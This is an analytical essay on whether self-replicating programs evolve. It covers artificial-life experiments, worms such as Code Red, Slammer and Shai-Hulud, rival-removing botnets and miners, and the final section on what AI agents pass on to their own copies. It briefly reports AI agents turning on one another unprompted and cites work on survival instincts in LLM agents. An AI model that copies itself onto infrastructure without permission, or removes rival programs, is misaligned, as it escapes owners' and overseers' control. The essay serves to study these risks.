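In Tierra and Avida, better copiers displaced worse ones. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran random 16-byte programs on an emulated Z80, a real processor, replicators that used the chip's built-in memory-copying instructions also replaced earlier ones that copied less directly. Similar behaviour also tends to evolve through different code. Lenski's 23 successful populations each reached EQU by a different route, taking between 51 and 721 steps, and Kumar's warriors converged in behaviour but not in code. This suggests that behaviour may be more reliable than code for recognising evolved replicators.

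Changing opponents were another common factor in these experiments. They led to a succession of parasites and resistant hosts in Tierra, hosts that performed harder functions in Zaman's work, and warriors that did well against many kinds of opponents in Core War.

The evidence for evolved parasitism is much narrower. Parasitism evolved again when Thearling and Ray built a version of Tierra whose programs could use several processors (*Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, 1994). Parasites flourished until about 150 million processor cycles into a typical run, when most programs became resistant. But that version kept Tierra's open access to other programs' code. Avida gives each program a private memory, and researchers put the parasites there themselves. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* states that a free-living program in Avida cannot evolve into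 a parasite, or a parasite into a free-living program. The designers of the Harvard world also supplied the attack themselves.

Program size depended on how Tierra shared out processor time. Equal turns favoured small programs. When Ray gave large programs more time than was proportionate to their size, programs grew, reaching over 23,000 instructions in one run.

The instruction set mattered just as much. In the first multi-processor version of Tierra, programs started with two processors and never evolved to use more. Thearling and Ray then added a few instructions that made it easier to divide the work, and programs with four processors evolved and took over.

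### From artificial worlds to real machines

Ray gave three reasons for keeping Tierra on a virtual computer. Machine code that evolved on real computers might produce viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. A system tied to one real machine would become obsolete along with it. Finally, real machine code might not evolve much, since almost any random change breaks it, and Ray thought this could make the other two reasons irrelevant.

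Brittleness still looks like a serious obstacle to evolution by random errors. Thearling and Ray report that Tierran programs often survive a random change, but only because the language was designed for it. Even in Avida, most mutations that have any effect are harmful or lethal, according to *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*. In the Z80 experiment, programs evolved in a real chip's instruction set, but they were only 16 bytes long, and the emulator redirected any attempt to use memory outside the pair, so random code could not fail in that way. A typical program on a cloud server is far longer and has no such protection.

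These experiments also needed frequent copying errors, which real computers almost never make. Lenski and colleagues point out that computer viruses, unlike Avida's programs, mutate only when somebody intervenes.

The Core War results weaken this objection, because a language model can propose changes that usually make sense. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even when OpenAI released it in April 2025, was enough to evolve programs in a language where small errors easily break them. A replicator whose code could be rewritten this way, such as a language model that copies itself, would not have to wait for random bit flips to produce useful changes.

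A larger difference from shared computing infrastructure is that none of the artificial worlds has an owner who objects to programs copying themselves.

| World | Source of the copying | Source of variation | What removes programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Hand-written ancestor | Random bit changes and faulty instructions | The reaper, once memory is 80% full |
| Avida | Hand-written ancestor | Copying errors | Offspring of neighbours |
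| *Computational Life* | Arose from random programs | Mutation, and programs rewriting one another | Overwriting by other programs |
| Core War with a language model | The search program | Rewriting by the language model | Better warriors of the same type |
| Harvard grid world | A built-in action | Noise added to network weights | Hunger, thirst, old age and attack |

Tierra's operating system gives every new program free memory and a processor, and it deletes nothing until the memory is nearly full. In the slot model, this means the removal rate $d$ is close to zero while there is space, so almost any program that can copy itself has a reproduction number far above 1. On a real cloud, copies need permission and money, and administrators may delete them at any time, even when most machines are idle. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about what happens among established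 replicators, but almost none about whether replicators could establish themselves against resistance.

Parasites like Tierra's would also have trouble on real machines, where operating systems normally keep one process out of another's memory. Parasitism could take other forms there, since programs still share disks, networks and budgets.

Finally, novelty tended to level off. In Tierra runs that favoured small programs, the programs stopped shrinking at 22, 27 or 30 instructions, depending on the run, however long it continued. In runs that favoured neither small nor large programs, lengths jumped from the eighties to between 400 and 800 instructions and then stayed in that range. In Thearling and Ray's multi-processor version, improvement stalled at a 40-instruction program with three useless instructions. It could not easily lose them because its length had to remain a multiple of four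 for its four processors to share the copying evenly. In Core War, the warriors' behaviour changed less with each round, although Kumar and colleagues expected part of this because each new champion made up a smaller share of the opposition.

Some of these limits arose because lineages got stuck, and others because the environments offered little more to gain. In Avida, for example, EQU was the hardest of the nine rewarded problems, so a program that had solved it had little left to gain. A public cloud is far larger and more varied than 60,000 instructions of memory, and people keep changing its software. The plateaus are therefore only weak evidence that replicators in a cloud would soon stop improving.

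## Computer worms: how they spread and whether they evolve

The first programs called worms ran on real computers, with the consent of the people who used them. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers shared a network and many stood idle at night. A worm consisted of segments running on different machines, and each segment stored the number of machines the whole worm should occupy. When a segment disappeared, the others searched for an idle machine, sent it a request to restart, and then sent it the program, but they could not force a busy machine to accept. Shoch and Hupp also left out code for writing to disks, so a worm could not damage a disk that somebody had left in an idle machine.

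New segments usually received a copy of the program running in an existing segment. The worms were therefore replicators, unlike an autoscaler's instances, and an error could pass from copy to copy. One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. Whenever someone restarted one, the worm soon took it over and it crashed again. They suspected that the program had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that it crashed each new machine before the segment there could join the worm. The worm still had too few segments, so the surviving ones kept searching for more machines. Shoch and Hupp stopped every segment with a network message they had prepared, but 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

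A copying error may have made copies of the program destructive and unable to copy themselves. If so, their reproduction number was zero, and the damage came from segments that were already running and kept sending out corrupted copies.

Worms could also outgrow their limit without any copying error. If someone disconnected the cable between the two segments of a worm, each segment would treat the other as lost and recruit a new partner, so there would be four segments when the cable was reconnected. Other worms responded too slowly to losses and died out. Shoch and Hupp eventually wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that logged every segment and could shrink or shut down a worm that grew too large. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

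Researchers gave up on worms as tools because a malfunction could be so serious, according to *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002). The worm that Robert Morris released at 18:00 on 2 November 1988 then demonstrated the danger. At 00:34 the next morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted a warning that there might be a virus loose on the internet. By then, computers across the United States were slowing to a halt.

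The slot model allows one copy per slot, but copies of Morris's worm piled up on machines it had already reached. Ten copies that share a processor each get about a tenth of its time, so together they search for new machines no faster than one copy would, and the owner is much more likely to notice them. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes the same problem in some early viruses, which infected the same program repeatedly. Later virus writers, who had seen earlier viruses fail, made theirs mark whatever they infected and skip anything already marked. This saved memory, but it also gave antivirus software something to look for, and defenders could put the mark on clean systems to prevent infection.

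### The growth of Code Red and Slammer

The records of Code Red and Slammer are good enough to compare with the slot model. If the slots are vulnerable machines and owners remove few copies, the number of infected machines should grow exponentially at first. The rate of new infections should peak when half the machines are infected, then fall as more attempts reach machines that already have the worm.

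Code Red infected Microsoft web server software. One version appeared on 12 July 2001 and spread slowly. A second appeared on 19 July and reached more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes. Growth was exponential only from about 11:00 to 16:30 UTC. The infection rate peaked at more than 2,000 new machines a minute, then slowed.

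The July curve ends abruptly because the worm's author had set it to stop spreading at midnight UTC. The worm started spreading again on 1 August and reached about 275,000 machines by the end of that day. The August curve shows saturation more clearly. New infections stayed above 20,000 an hour from 13:00 to 17:00 and then fell because few vulnerable machines were left. Moore and colleagues think the total was lower than in July because owners had installed the patch that fixed the flaw.

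Restarting a machine cleared the worm from memory but left the machine open to reinfection, so restarts raise the removal rate $d$ in the slot model. Patching a machine removed it from the vulnerable population, so patches lower $K$. On 19 July the worm was so common that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch.

Owners were slow to patch even after the July outbreak. Each day Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 machines drawn at random from those infected on 19 July. In the last week of July the number of patched machines rose by an average of only 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage of the worm's expected return. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% once the worm was spreading again. By 14 August, 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom had the patch but only 13% of those in China, so conditions for the worm differed greatly between countries.

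Copies of the worm were also hard to count, because many networks regularly give their machines new addresses and one infected machine could appear in the records many times. Over two weeks in August, two million internet addresses sent out the worm, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Estimating the population from the total number of addresses would have given a figure several times too high.

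Slammer, which infected Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, was far faster. It doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, report, and infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Code Red's copies had spent most of their time waiting for replies from other machines, while Slammer's did not wait at all. Early on, each copy sent an average of about 4,000 probes a second to addresses chosen more or less at random. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, so the copying rate was roughly

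$$b \approx 4{,}000 \times \frac{75{,}000}{4{,}300{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.07 \text{ per second}$$

That gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds. The fit improves if more than 75,000 machines were vulnerable, which the researchers thought likely. The formula also shows why patching is so effective against a worm of this kind. Patching half the vulnerable machines halves the number the worm can reach and also halves its copying rate, because each new infection then takes twice as many probes.

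At 8.5 seconds per doubling, Slammer would have infected 75,000 machines in about 2.3 minutes. It took longer because many networks ran out of capacity. After about three minutes, its copies were sending more than 55 million probes a second in total. If 75,000 copies shared that traffic equally, each could send only about 730 probes a second instead of 4,000. Moore and colleagues observed that new copies added less and less to the worm's growth because they competed with earlier ones for bandwidth. Slammer's growth therefore lowered its copying rate $b$, whereas the slot model holds $b$ constant and growth slows only because free slots run out.

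Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but protected hardly any machines, since the worm had already infected nearly all the vulnerable ones. Spreading this fast also gives a worm little opportunity to adapt. A worm that infects all the machines available to it in about 16 doublings goes through few generations, and afterwards new copies can appear only where old ones have been removed.

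### Where new versions came from

The two versions of Code Red were identical except in how they chose addresses. Every copy of the first version worked through the same lists, so new copies mostly tried machines that earlier copies had already tried. In the second version, each copy generated its own list. This difference turned a minor nuisance into one of the largest epidemics of its time. Because it affected how well the worm spread and every copy inherited it, the two versions meet Lewontin's conditions. But a programmer almost certainly made the change to correct a mistake, and the better of two finished designs then spread.

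A third worm, CodeRedII, appeared on 4 August and exploited the same flaw. Despite its name, which came from text in its code, it was unrelated to the other two. Worms that infect the same machines one after another may therefore look like a lineage even if they are unrelated.

In 1994, Spafford considered whether computer viruses evolve. Several thousand viruses were known, some with more than a dozen variants. A variant might differ from the original by two or three instructions, or in its messages, trigger and replication method. As far as he could tell, programmers had made all of these changes, and he concluded that no computer virus evolves in the usual sense of the word. He thought someone could conceivably write a virus that evolves, but that it would probably be larger than the operating system it ran on, and so might not find enough hosts.

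Selection could still favor some human-written variants over others. But Spafford's evidence counts against adaptation without a programmer, which a population of replicators would need if nobody maintained it.

*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) compares 25 years of malware history to ecological succession, in which one community of species replaces another as conditions at a site change, as when shrubs and then trees take over a field. The new species usually arrive from elsewhere rather than evolving there. The comparison understates the role of descent in some cases, since programmers often reuse old code, but it fits unrelated newcomers such as CodeRedII well.

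### Why ordinary programs rarely improve by accident

Some malware changes automatically. Polymorphic viruses encode each copy differently, so a scanner looking for a fixed sequence of bytes will miss it. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, call this cryptic variation, because the copies look different but do the same things. They contrast it with functional variation, where the behaviour changes. Software that detects a virus by its behaviour works equally well against every disguised copy, and could wipe out the whole population. They therefore argue that without functional variation no copy can have a reproductive advantage over another.

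When a scanner looks for byte patterns, unrecognised copies survive better than recognised ones. Adaptation by natural selection also requires heredity, which is missing here because a copy that escapes thanks to its disguise gives its offspring a new disguise. The offspring of survivors are therefore no harder to detect than any others, and the population does not get better at evading the scanner, however many copies the scanner removes.

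Functional change is difficult because most mutations break ordinary code. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate that in artificial life systems, between several and tens of percent of mutations leave a working program. On the x86 processors used in most personal computers, only a fraction of a percent of the code tolerates a mutation. Suppose a random change leaves a program working 20% of the time in one system and 0.5% of the time in the other. After two random changes, one program in 25 still works in the first system and one in 40,000 in the second. Most of the programs that still work will have gained nothing from the changes.

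Short generations can make up for this only if copying produces variants and some of the variants work. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a laboratory population of *E. coli* that evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and they point out that computer viruses could go through that many within weeks. But computers copy files almost perfectly, so malware produces almost no variants, and because code is fragile, few variants would work. Iliopoulos and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that malware could get round the fragility, and predicted that detection by behaviour would then quickly fail. They also acknowledged that self-evolving malware had yet to appear and that some attempts to write it had failed. As far as they knew, people had written all of the more than 700,000 new malicious programs created in 2007.

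A few reported accidents came closer to evolution. In one, random damage to a virus called CIH altered a part of its code that it did not need for copying. The damaged version still spread, and most scanners no longer recognised it. If its copies kept the damage, this was natural selection on a random mutation, though a very small case because the virus gained no new ability.

The other accident involved macro viruses, which are small programs inside documents. A fault in Microsoft Word corrupted them at random and created thousands of variants. Many of these still worked, because the viruses contained instructions for handling errors and Word often skipped the damaged parts. A variant could spread as long as the one command that copied the virus was intact. How easily random changes break a program therefore depends on the language it is written in, and some software on real computers tolerates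 them nearly as well as Tierra does.

Malware has also occasionally combined by accident. Spafford mentions two strains of a Macintosh virus that produced hybrids unlike either parent, most of which could not reproduce. A virus called Pinfi infected worms and spread with them. Security products did not always recognise the combination, which helped both programs survive.

So malware has evolved without human help only in the weakest sense. Chance has produced a few heritable variants that survived, some of them with an advantage, but none of these cases shows one useful accidental change building on another.

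### Shai-Hulud and its successors

The most prominent recent worms spread through software packages. These are ready-made components that developers download from public registries such as npm, the largest for the programming language JavaScript. Shai-Hulud, first seen in September 2025, published infected versions of packages under the names of developers it had already compromised, and other developers then installed them.

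Official counts of the npm worm's spread differ widely. On 23 September 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported over 500 affected packages in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), while CSA Singapore reported over 180 in *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025). After a new version appeared in November, New Zealand's NCSC reported almost 500 packages in *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), while NHS England reported more than 800 and expected the number to grow.

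The next large wave came on 11 May 2026, when a group called TeamPCP released the Mini Shai-Hulud version into packages from the TanStack project, reaching 42 of them within six minutes. By the end of the day Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages. A variant called ChainDrop followed in August. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* counted more than 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than 1,300.

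None of these figures can be compared with Code Red's 359,000, because they count packages instead of machines. Reports also quote monthly downloads, as in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). These measure how popular the packages normally are, and many of the downloads would have been of clean versions. One package, keyv, had over 600 million downloads in the month before ChainDrop reached it. A wave can therefore look much larger than the last one because it began in a more popular package.

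CISA told organisations to go back to package versions from before 16 September 2025, which kept the worm from reaching new hosts, and to replace all developer credentials, which stopped existing copies from publishing more. During the May 2026 wave, NHS England required organisations that found evidence of compromise to report it immediately. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, NHS England was the first government body to issue an alert about that campaign, and CISA had not yet issued one.

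Shai-Hulud changed quickly, but people made the changes. Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud* lists four named versions, with dates of appearance from September 2025 to April 2026. According to Akamai, the worm's source code became public on 12 May, the day after the TanStack wave. Copycats soon followed. *Mini Shai-Hulud worm turns public, NCC Group warns* (Salivio, 2026) reports that by June the security company NCC Group was describing the worm as a publicly available tool for multiple attackers.

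Publication probably made the worm's development more like natural selection, because many people can now alter the same program and others are likely to copy the versions that spread best. Programmers still supply the variation, although a worm driven by an AI model might supply its own. The public figures cannot show whether this selection is happening, because they do not separate the effect of a version's changes from that of where its author released it.

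Old versions of a worm can also return unchanged. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in September 2026, after a gap of 111 days, the security company Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud payload in four newly published package releases. By October, Trent (2026) could cite three such campaigns that year in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*. Spafford warned in 1994 that even if people stopped writing viruses, existing ones would keep spreading for many years from infected machines and archived disks. Unlike an extinct species, a worm can start again from a single stored file after defenders have removed every running copy.

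## Botnets and mining malware: rivals for the same machines

Code Red and Slammer made no money for anyone, but the operators of botnets and mining malware can earn money from a machine for as long as they control it. They therefore have reason to care who else is using it.

Mining shows the conflict most clearly. A cryptocurrency network pays computers to solve puzzles by trial and error. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) explains that miners usually join a pool, which divides each reward in proportion to the number of guesses per second each member contributes. If a server can make 1,000 guesses per second, a mining program running alone on it earns the income from all 1,000. Two equally demanding programs make 500 each, so removing one doubles the other's income.

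Botnets that flood websites with traffic lose less than miners do by sharing a machine, because two of them interfere with each other only when both attack at once. But sharing is a poor policy when the rival doesn't share. A miner that leaves a rival running keeps half its income if the rival does the same, but loses all of it if the rival is built to remove competitors.

### Malware that removes its rivals

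The best-documented case in the cloud involves two mining groups, Pacha and Rocke. Sanmillan (2019), in *Technical Analysis*, reported that Pacha, which had been attacking Linux servers since September 2018, was making great efforts to disrupt Rocke's mining. Within a week, the European Union's computer emergency team, CERT-EU (2019), circulated a memo on the contest, reporting that one group removed any other mining malware it found on a machine.

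Such contests do not always have a lasting winner. Trend Micro's *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups* charts a typical day on which two other groups, Kinsing and 8220, repeatedly took the same cloud machine from each other. Some groups avoid competition by focusing on different parts of a system.

Mirai, a botnet of home routers, cameras and video recorders that appeared in August 2016, removed competing malware, including other versions of Mirai. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports this behaviour in a sample from 29 September 2016, the day before Mirai's source code became public. The operators also attacked one another's equipment. Mirai botnets attacked 47 of the 484 internet addresses that issued commands to Mirai botnets.

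Griffioen and Doerr (2020), in *Examining Mirai's Battle over the Internet of Things*, set up 7,500 decoy devices and recorded 300 million attempts to compromise them. They also followed 39 Mirai variants on about 200,000 real devices. Control of a device often changed when it restarted or when another operator's malware took over. All these programs remove rivals because somebody programmed them to, unlike the Claude agents that turned on one another without being told to.

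The ability to take over a machine can change which program wins. In the slot model, a new copy can land only on a free slot, and variant B, with a reproduction number of 3, displaces variant A, with 2. Suppose A can also seize slots that B holds, and $c$ is the share of those attempts that succeed. When A arrives among 667 copies of B, its hourly growth rate per copy is

$$0.50\left(1-\tfrac{667}{1{,}000}\right)-0.25+0.50\,c\left(\tfrac{667}{1{,}000}\right)\approx -0.083+0.33\,c$$

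This is positive when $c$ is above about one quarter. A then spreads and eventually excludes B, although B would do better if neither could evict the other.

### The rise and fall of Mirai

Antonakakis and colleagues measured Mirai by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for its probes. Over seven months the probes came from 55.4 million addresses, but the botnet never had more than about 600,000 devices at once. As with Code Red, devices kept changing addresses, so the researchers counted the devices active at the start of each hour.

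Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016. It had infected 834 devices within a minute, about 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. Its early doubling time was about 75 minutes, twice as long as Code Red's. It spread much faster in the first few minutes, probably because a two-hour scan had already found victims. The population levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000 in September, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

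The November peak came from a variant that could exploit a flaw in certain home routers, and faded after the German provider Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers. Much of the longer decline happened in a few networks. Telefónica Colombia had 38,589 fewer infected devices in February than in September, a fall of 98.5%, which suggests that some network operators took action. A copy's removal rate therefore depended heavily on whose network it was in.

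Mirai spread less directly than a worm. An infected device searched for others and reported them to a server, and a separate program under the operator's control then installed Mirai on them. Bursztein adds in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that new victims received the latest version. Mirai's copies therefore resemble the instances an autoscaler starts, and a chance improvement in the copy on one camera would not have passed to the devices that camera found.

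The operators also had to keep adding infections. Griffioen and Doerr conclude that Mirai and its variants would have died out without this constant help, which means that their reproduction number was below 1. In the slot model, if an operator adds $s$ copies an hour and free slots are plentiful, the population settles at

$$N=\frac{s}{d-b}$$

With a copying rate $b$ of 0.20 per hour and a removal rate $d$ of 0.25, $R$ is 0.8. An operator who adds 1,000 copies an hour can maintain a botnet of 20,000. If the operator stops adding them, the botnet halves about every 14 hours. A large, stable population therefore does not prove that a program can sustain itself.

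### What followed the release of Mirai's source code

On 30 September 2016 Mirai's author published its source code, and other people began to run their own versions. This was an unplanned test of descent with modification, in which programmers supplied the variation. Selection came from operators, who had reason to keep running profitable versions, and from defenders, who removed what they could.

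Descent is easy to see in the Mirai family. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 samples and found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. They drew a family tree of the password lists in the samples, with the published list at its root and many different modifications branching from it. Liu and Wang analysed over 32,000 samples for *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) and reported that malware developers were continually adding new ways to infect devices and new forms of attack. One descendant, Satori, peaked at almost 700,000 devices, according to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025). The family was still active in early 2025, when Mirai-based traffic was the third most common type of network-layer flooding attack, according to Cloudflare figures cited in Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*.

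Whether the modifications caused the success is much less clear. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated each botnet's size from how often its devices looked up their control servers through one large American internet provider. The botnet with the highest peak, 61,440 lookups in a day, showed no sign of modification in the samples they had. The original botnet came second with 58,335, and a heavily modified one came third with 36,378. Another that rapidly added new passwords ranked only 19th of the 33. These rankings are rough because most infected devices were outside the United States, but they give little support to the idea that the versions that changed most did best.

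The router variant is better evidence that a modification could help, since infections rose sharply when it appeared, but the gain lasted only until the routers were patched.

A botnet's size also depends on how hard its operator works. If two operators run identical programs but one adds twice as many infections an hour, that operator's botnet will be twice as large. Operators value size only for the income it brings, and that income depends on customers. Daniel Kaye, who wrote the router variant, admitted in court that an internet provider in Liberia had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitors. A version with a rich customer may stay in use even if it spreads poorly.

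Two later botnets, Hajime and Mozi, lost devices slowly after their developers stopped changing them. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) tracked both botnets, which build on Mirai's code, from July 2022 to February 2023. Nobody had updated Hajime since 2018, and police had arrested Mozi's operators in June 2021. Infected devices pass files and commands to one another, so they need no central server. Hajime averaged about 14,300 devices a day and Mozi about 17,100, with average daily losses of only 11.5 and 1.3 devices.

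These botnets persisted without maintenance, but there is no sign that they improved. Earlier studies had found that populations jumped whenever an author added a new way of infecting devices, but Böck and colleagues saw no such jumps. Hajime's median infection lasted 5.55 hours, compared with about 5 hours in 2018. (Both botnets give a device a new identity when it restarts, so many of these short infections were on devices that were soon infected again.) One would expect to see no improvement if people had supplied all the useful variation.

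Hajime and Mozi also barely compete. On any given day they shared fewer than 1% of their addresses, and over eight months Böck and colleagues found only 611 cases in which one might have taken a device from the other. Hajime can infect devices in 10 ways and Mozi in 15, but they have only four in common. The slot model predicts exclusion when programs need the same resource, so the survival of both botnets is consistent with it. Böck and colleagues suspect that the botnets' developers chose different targets to avoid competition.

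### Selection or imitation

Griffioen and Doerr found that malware authors adopt their competitors' strategies over time, and Griffioen's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022) describes authors adding information from rivals' password lists to their own. A useful trait can therefore become common even if the programs that first had it don't leave more copies.

Counting how many infected devices carry a trait cannot show whether it spread through selection or through copying between operators. For example, one of ten botnets with 1,000 devices each might have a better password list. If that botnet grows to 5,000 devices while the others shrink to about 556 each, selection has spread the list to half of all infected devices. If four other operators copy the list instead and every botnet stays at 1,000 devices, the list also reaches half of all infected devices, but no botnet has gained on any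 other.

Distinguishing selection from imitation requires a family tree of the programs and the size of each branch over time. If selection spread the trait, the branch where it first appeared should grow at the expense of the others, whereas imitation should make the trait appear in separate branches. Antonakakis and colleagues had both kinds of data, but their figures for branch size came from one provider and would also reflect operators' efforts to add infections.

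Shared suppliers can make campaigns look alike, just as imitation can. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found one freely available mining program in 262 separate campaigns. These campaigns look related because their operators downloaded the same software.

### The mining malware economy

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil examined about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and identified 1.2 million of them as mining malware or its supporting programs. Many samples contained the address of the account that received the proceeds. Several mining pools publish what they pay to each account, so the researchers could add up the payments instead of estimating them from the number of infected machines. They grouped samples into campaigns if the samples shared an account, a download source or other infrastructure.

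Most of the money was in Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary computers can mine profitably. The researchers traced payments of about 741,000 Monero to 2,235 campaigns. The payments were worth roughly $58 million at the exchange rates of the time and made up over 4% of all Monero in circulation. The dollar figures are less reliable because nobody knows when the criminals sold. One campaign mined about 32,900 Monero worth $53,000 when the pools paid it, while another mined about 22,500 worth $5 million.

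The top ten campaigns received about 60% of the Monero, and the largest alone received 22%. Nine in ten campaigns earned less than 100 Monero.

| Monero earned | Campaigns | Lasted less than a year | Lasted four years | Still active after April 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,013 | 69.6% | 0% | 24.6% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 11.0% | 3.2% | 57.8% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 1.9% | 9.4% | 49.1% |
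| Over 10,000 | 15 | 0% | 53.3% | 33.3% |

The campaigns that earned the most had usually lasted the longest, but this does not show that some quality of the campaigns caused both, since a longer campaign has more time to earn. Start dates also differed. Nearly half of the 15 largest campaigns started in 2014, the year Monero was released. Over half of the smallest started in 2018, so they could not have lasted much more than a year before the study ended in April 2019.

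The last column refers to a change in Monero's mining algorithm. Monero changed it three times during the study, and miners had to update their software each time to keep earning. About 72% of campaigns had stopped by the first change, in April 2018, 89% by the second, in October 2018, and 96% by the third, in March 2019. Some had probably ended for other reasons, and some may have needed more time to update after March. Still, the changes seem to have eliminated many campaigns whose operators did not update their software.

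Selection acted on operators more than on programs. An outdated miner earned nothing, but its copies could keep running and using victims' processors after the business had failed. An operator could also replace every copy with a new version and stay in business. Many operators paid other criminals to install their miners, so the number of their copies depended on their budgets. The lifetime of a campaign is therefore a poor measure of how well a program survives.

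### Does moderate use of a machine pay?

Using more of a host's processor lets a miner produce more but raises the risk of losing the host, so selection might favour miners that leave some of the processor free. Some mining malware does this, which shows that its authors expect it to be an advantage but doesn't show that it is one.

Halving a miner's processor use increases its total income only if it more than doubles the time to removal. A miner that uses the whole processor and lasts 100 hours earns the income from 100 processor-hours. One that uses half the processor must last more than 200 hours to earn more.

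Rivals make moderation less profitable. If a moderate miner leaves half the processor free and a second miner takes it, the owner notices a fully loaded machine and may remove both. The moderate miner then earns half as much without lasting any longer. Moderation is therefore most likely to be profitable for a program that has the machine to itself, which gives malware authors another reason to remove competitors.

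A good test would compare how long infections last when the same malware runs at different levels of processor use on similar machines. To demonstrate selection, it would also have to show that copies inherit their level of use and that longer-lived copies produce more copies or bring in more money.

None of the studies above makes this comparison. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil come closest. They recorded how many processor threads (parallel streams of work) a sample used and how long campaigns were active, but did not compare the two. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because four threads can occupy all of a small computer but only a quarter of a server with 16 cores, and a campaign can outlast thousands of individual infections. Böck and colleagues did measure individual infections, but not how much of each device the malware used. Mozi infections had a longer median lifetime than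 Hajime infections (7.32 hours against 5.55) but a shorter mean (41 hours against 97). The two botnets infect different devices in different places, which could explain the difference without any effect of moderation.

Kaye's variant knocked 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline, although he said he had only wanted to control them quietly. The company patched its routers soon afterwards, and infections fell. The outage probably sped up the malware's removal, but a bug during infection caused the outage, and one episode is weak evidence about the best level of host use.

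### Mining and stolen AI computing in clouds

Mining has been a common use of compromised cloud machines for years. Google's first *Threat Horizons* report, in 2021, found that attackers used most of the compromised machines in its sample for mining, according to ITPro's *Hacked Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers*. AMBCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, gives the figure as 86% of 50 recently compromised machines. The sample was small and came from one provider, so it does not establish a rate for clouds in general.

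In a 2026 report covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds*, Google said that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its mass exploitation had shrunk from weeks to days. Within 48 hours of the disclosure of the React2Shell flaw in December 2025, several groups were installing mining malware. Groups that arrive at once are likely to find the same machines, and the first to infect a machine gains little if the next can take it over.

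Recorded Future (2026), a security company, reports that attackers are also increasingly targeting language models and other AI services that victims run in the cloud. The size of this trend has not been measured, so it cannot be compared with mining.

Competition over stolen AI services may work differently from competition over a processor. When a cloud provider runs the model on its own machines, two thieves using the same customer's account don't necessarily slow each other down. But they share the account's quota and budget, and the more they use, the sooner the customer is likely to notice the bill.

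## What an AI agent passes on to its copies

An AI agent can pass on its weights, its instructions (text that sets its task and character), its memory files (notes on what has happened so far) and its tool code (the programs through which the model acts). Worms and botnets hardly evolved without programmers, but some parts of an agent change far more easily than a worm's code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes improvements that change the model from those that change the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it.

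| Carrier | How exact is a copy? | Where do differences come from? | What does a copy cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact | Further training | Up to about a terabyte of data, and hardware that can run the model |
| Instructions | Exact | Edits by the agent or a person | Tens of kilobytes |
| Memory files | Exact, but the agent keeps rewriting them | Experience, and mistakes in summaries | About a megabyte |
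| Tool code | Exact | Rewriting by the agent or a programmer | Little to copy, more to test |

A model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte. The text files that distinguish one agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes, or perhaps a megabyte with accumulated notes. At 10 megabits a second, the megabyte takes about a second to upload and the terabyte about nine days. The sizes come from *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax.

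An agent that copies its own current files passes on what it has acquired, unlike a container restarted from its stored image. Animals mostly cannot pass on what they acquire. *OpenLife* (2026) reports that six agents with lasting memories became distinct individuals over about twelve weeks, and copies could inherit differences stored in those memories.

Other differences would not be inherited. In the simulated world of *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents with identical prompts still differed in how much energy they saved before reproducing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so identical agents can act differently. If nothing in an agent's files records the difference, its copies start out the same as the other agents' copies.

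### Why exact copies of weights do not adapt

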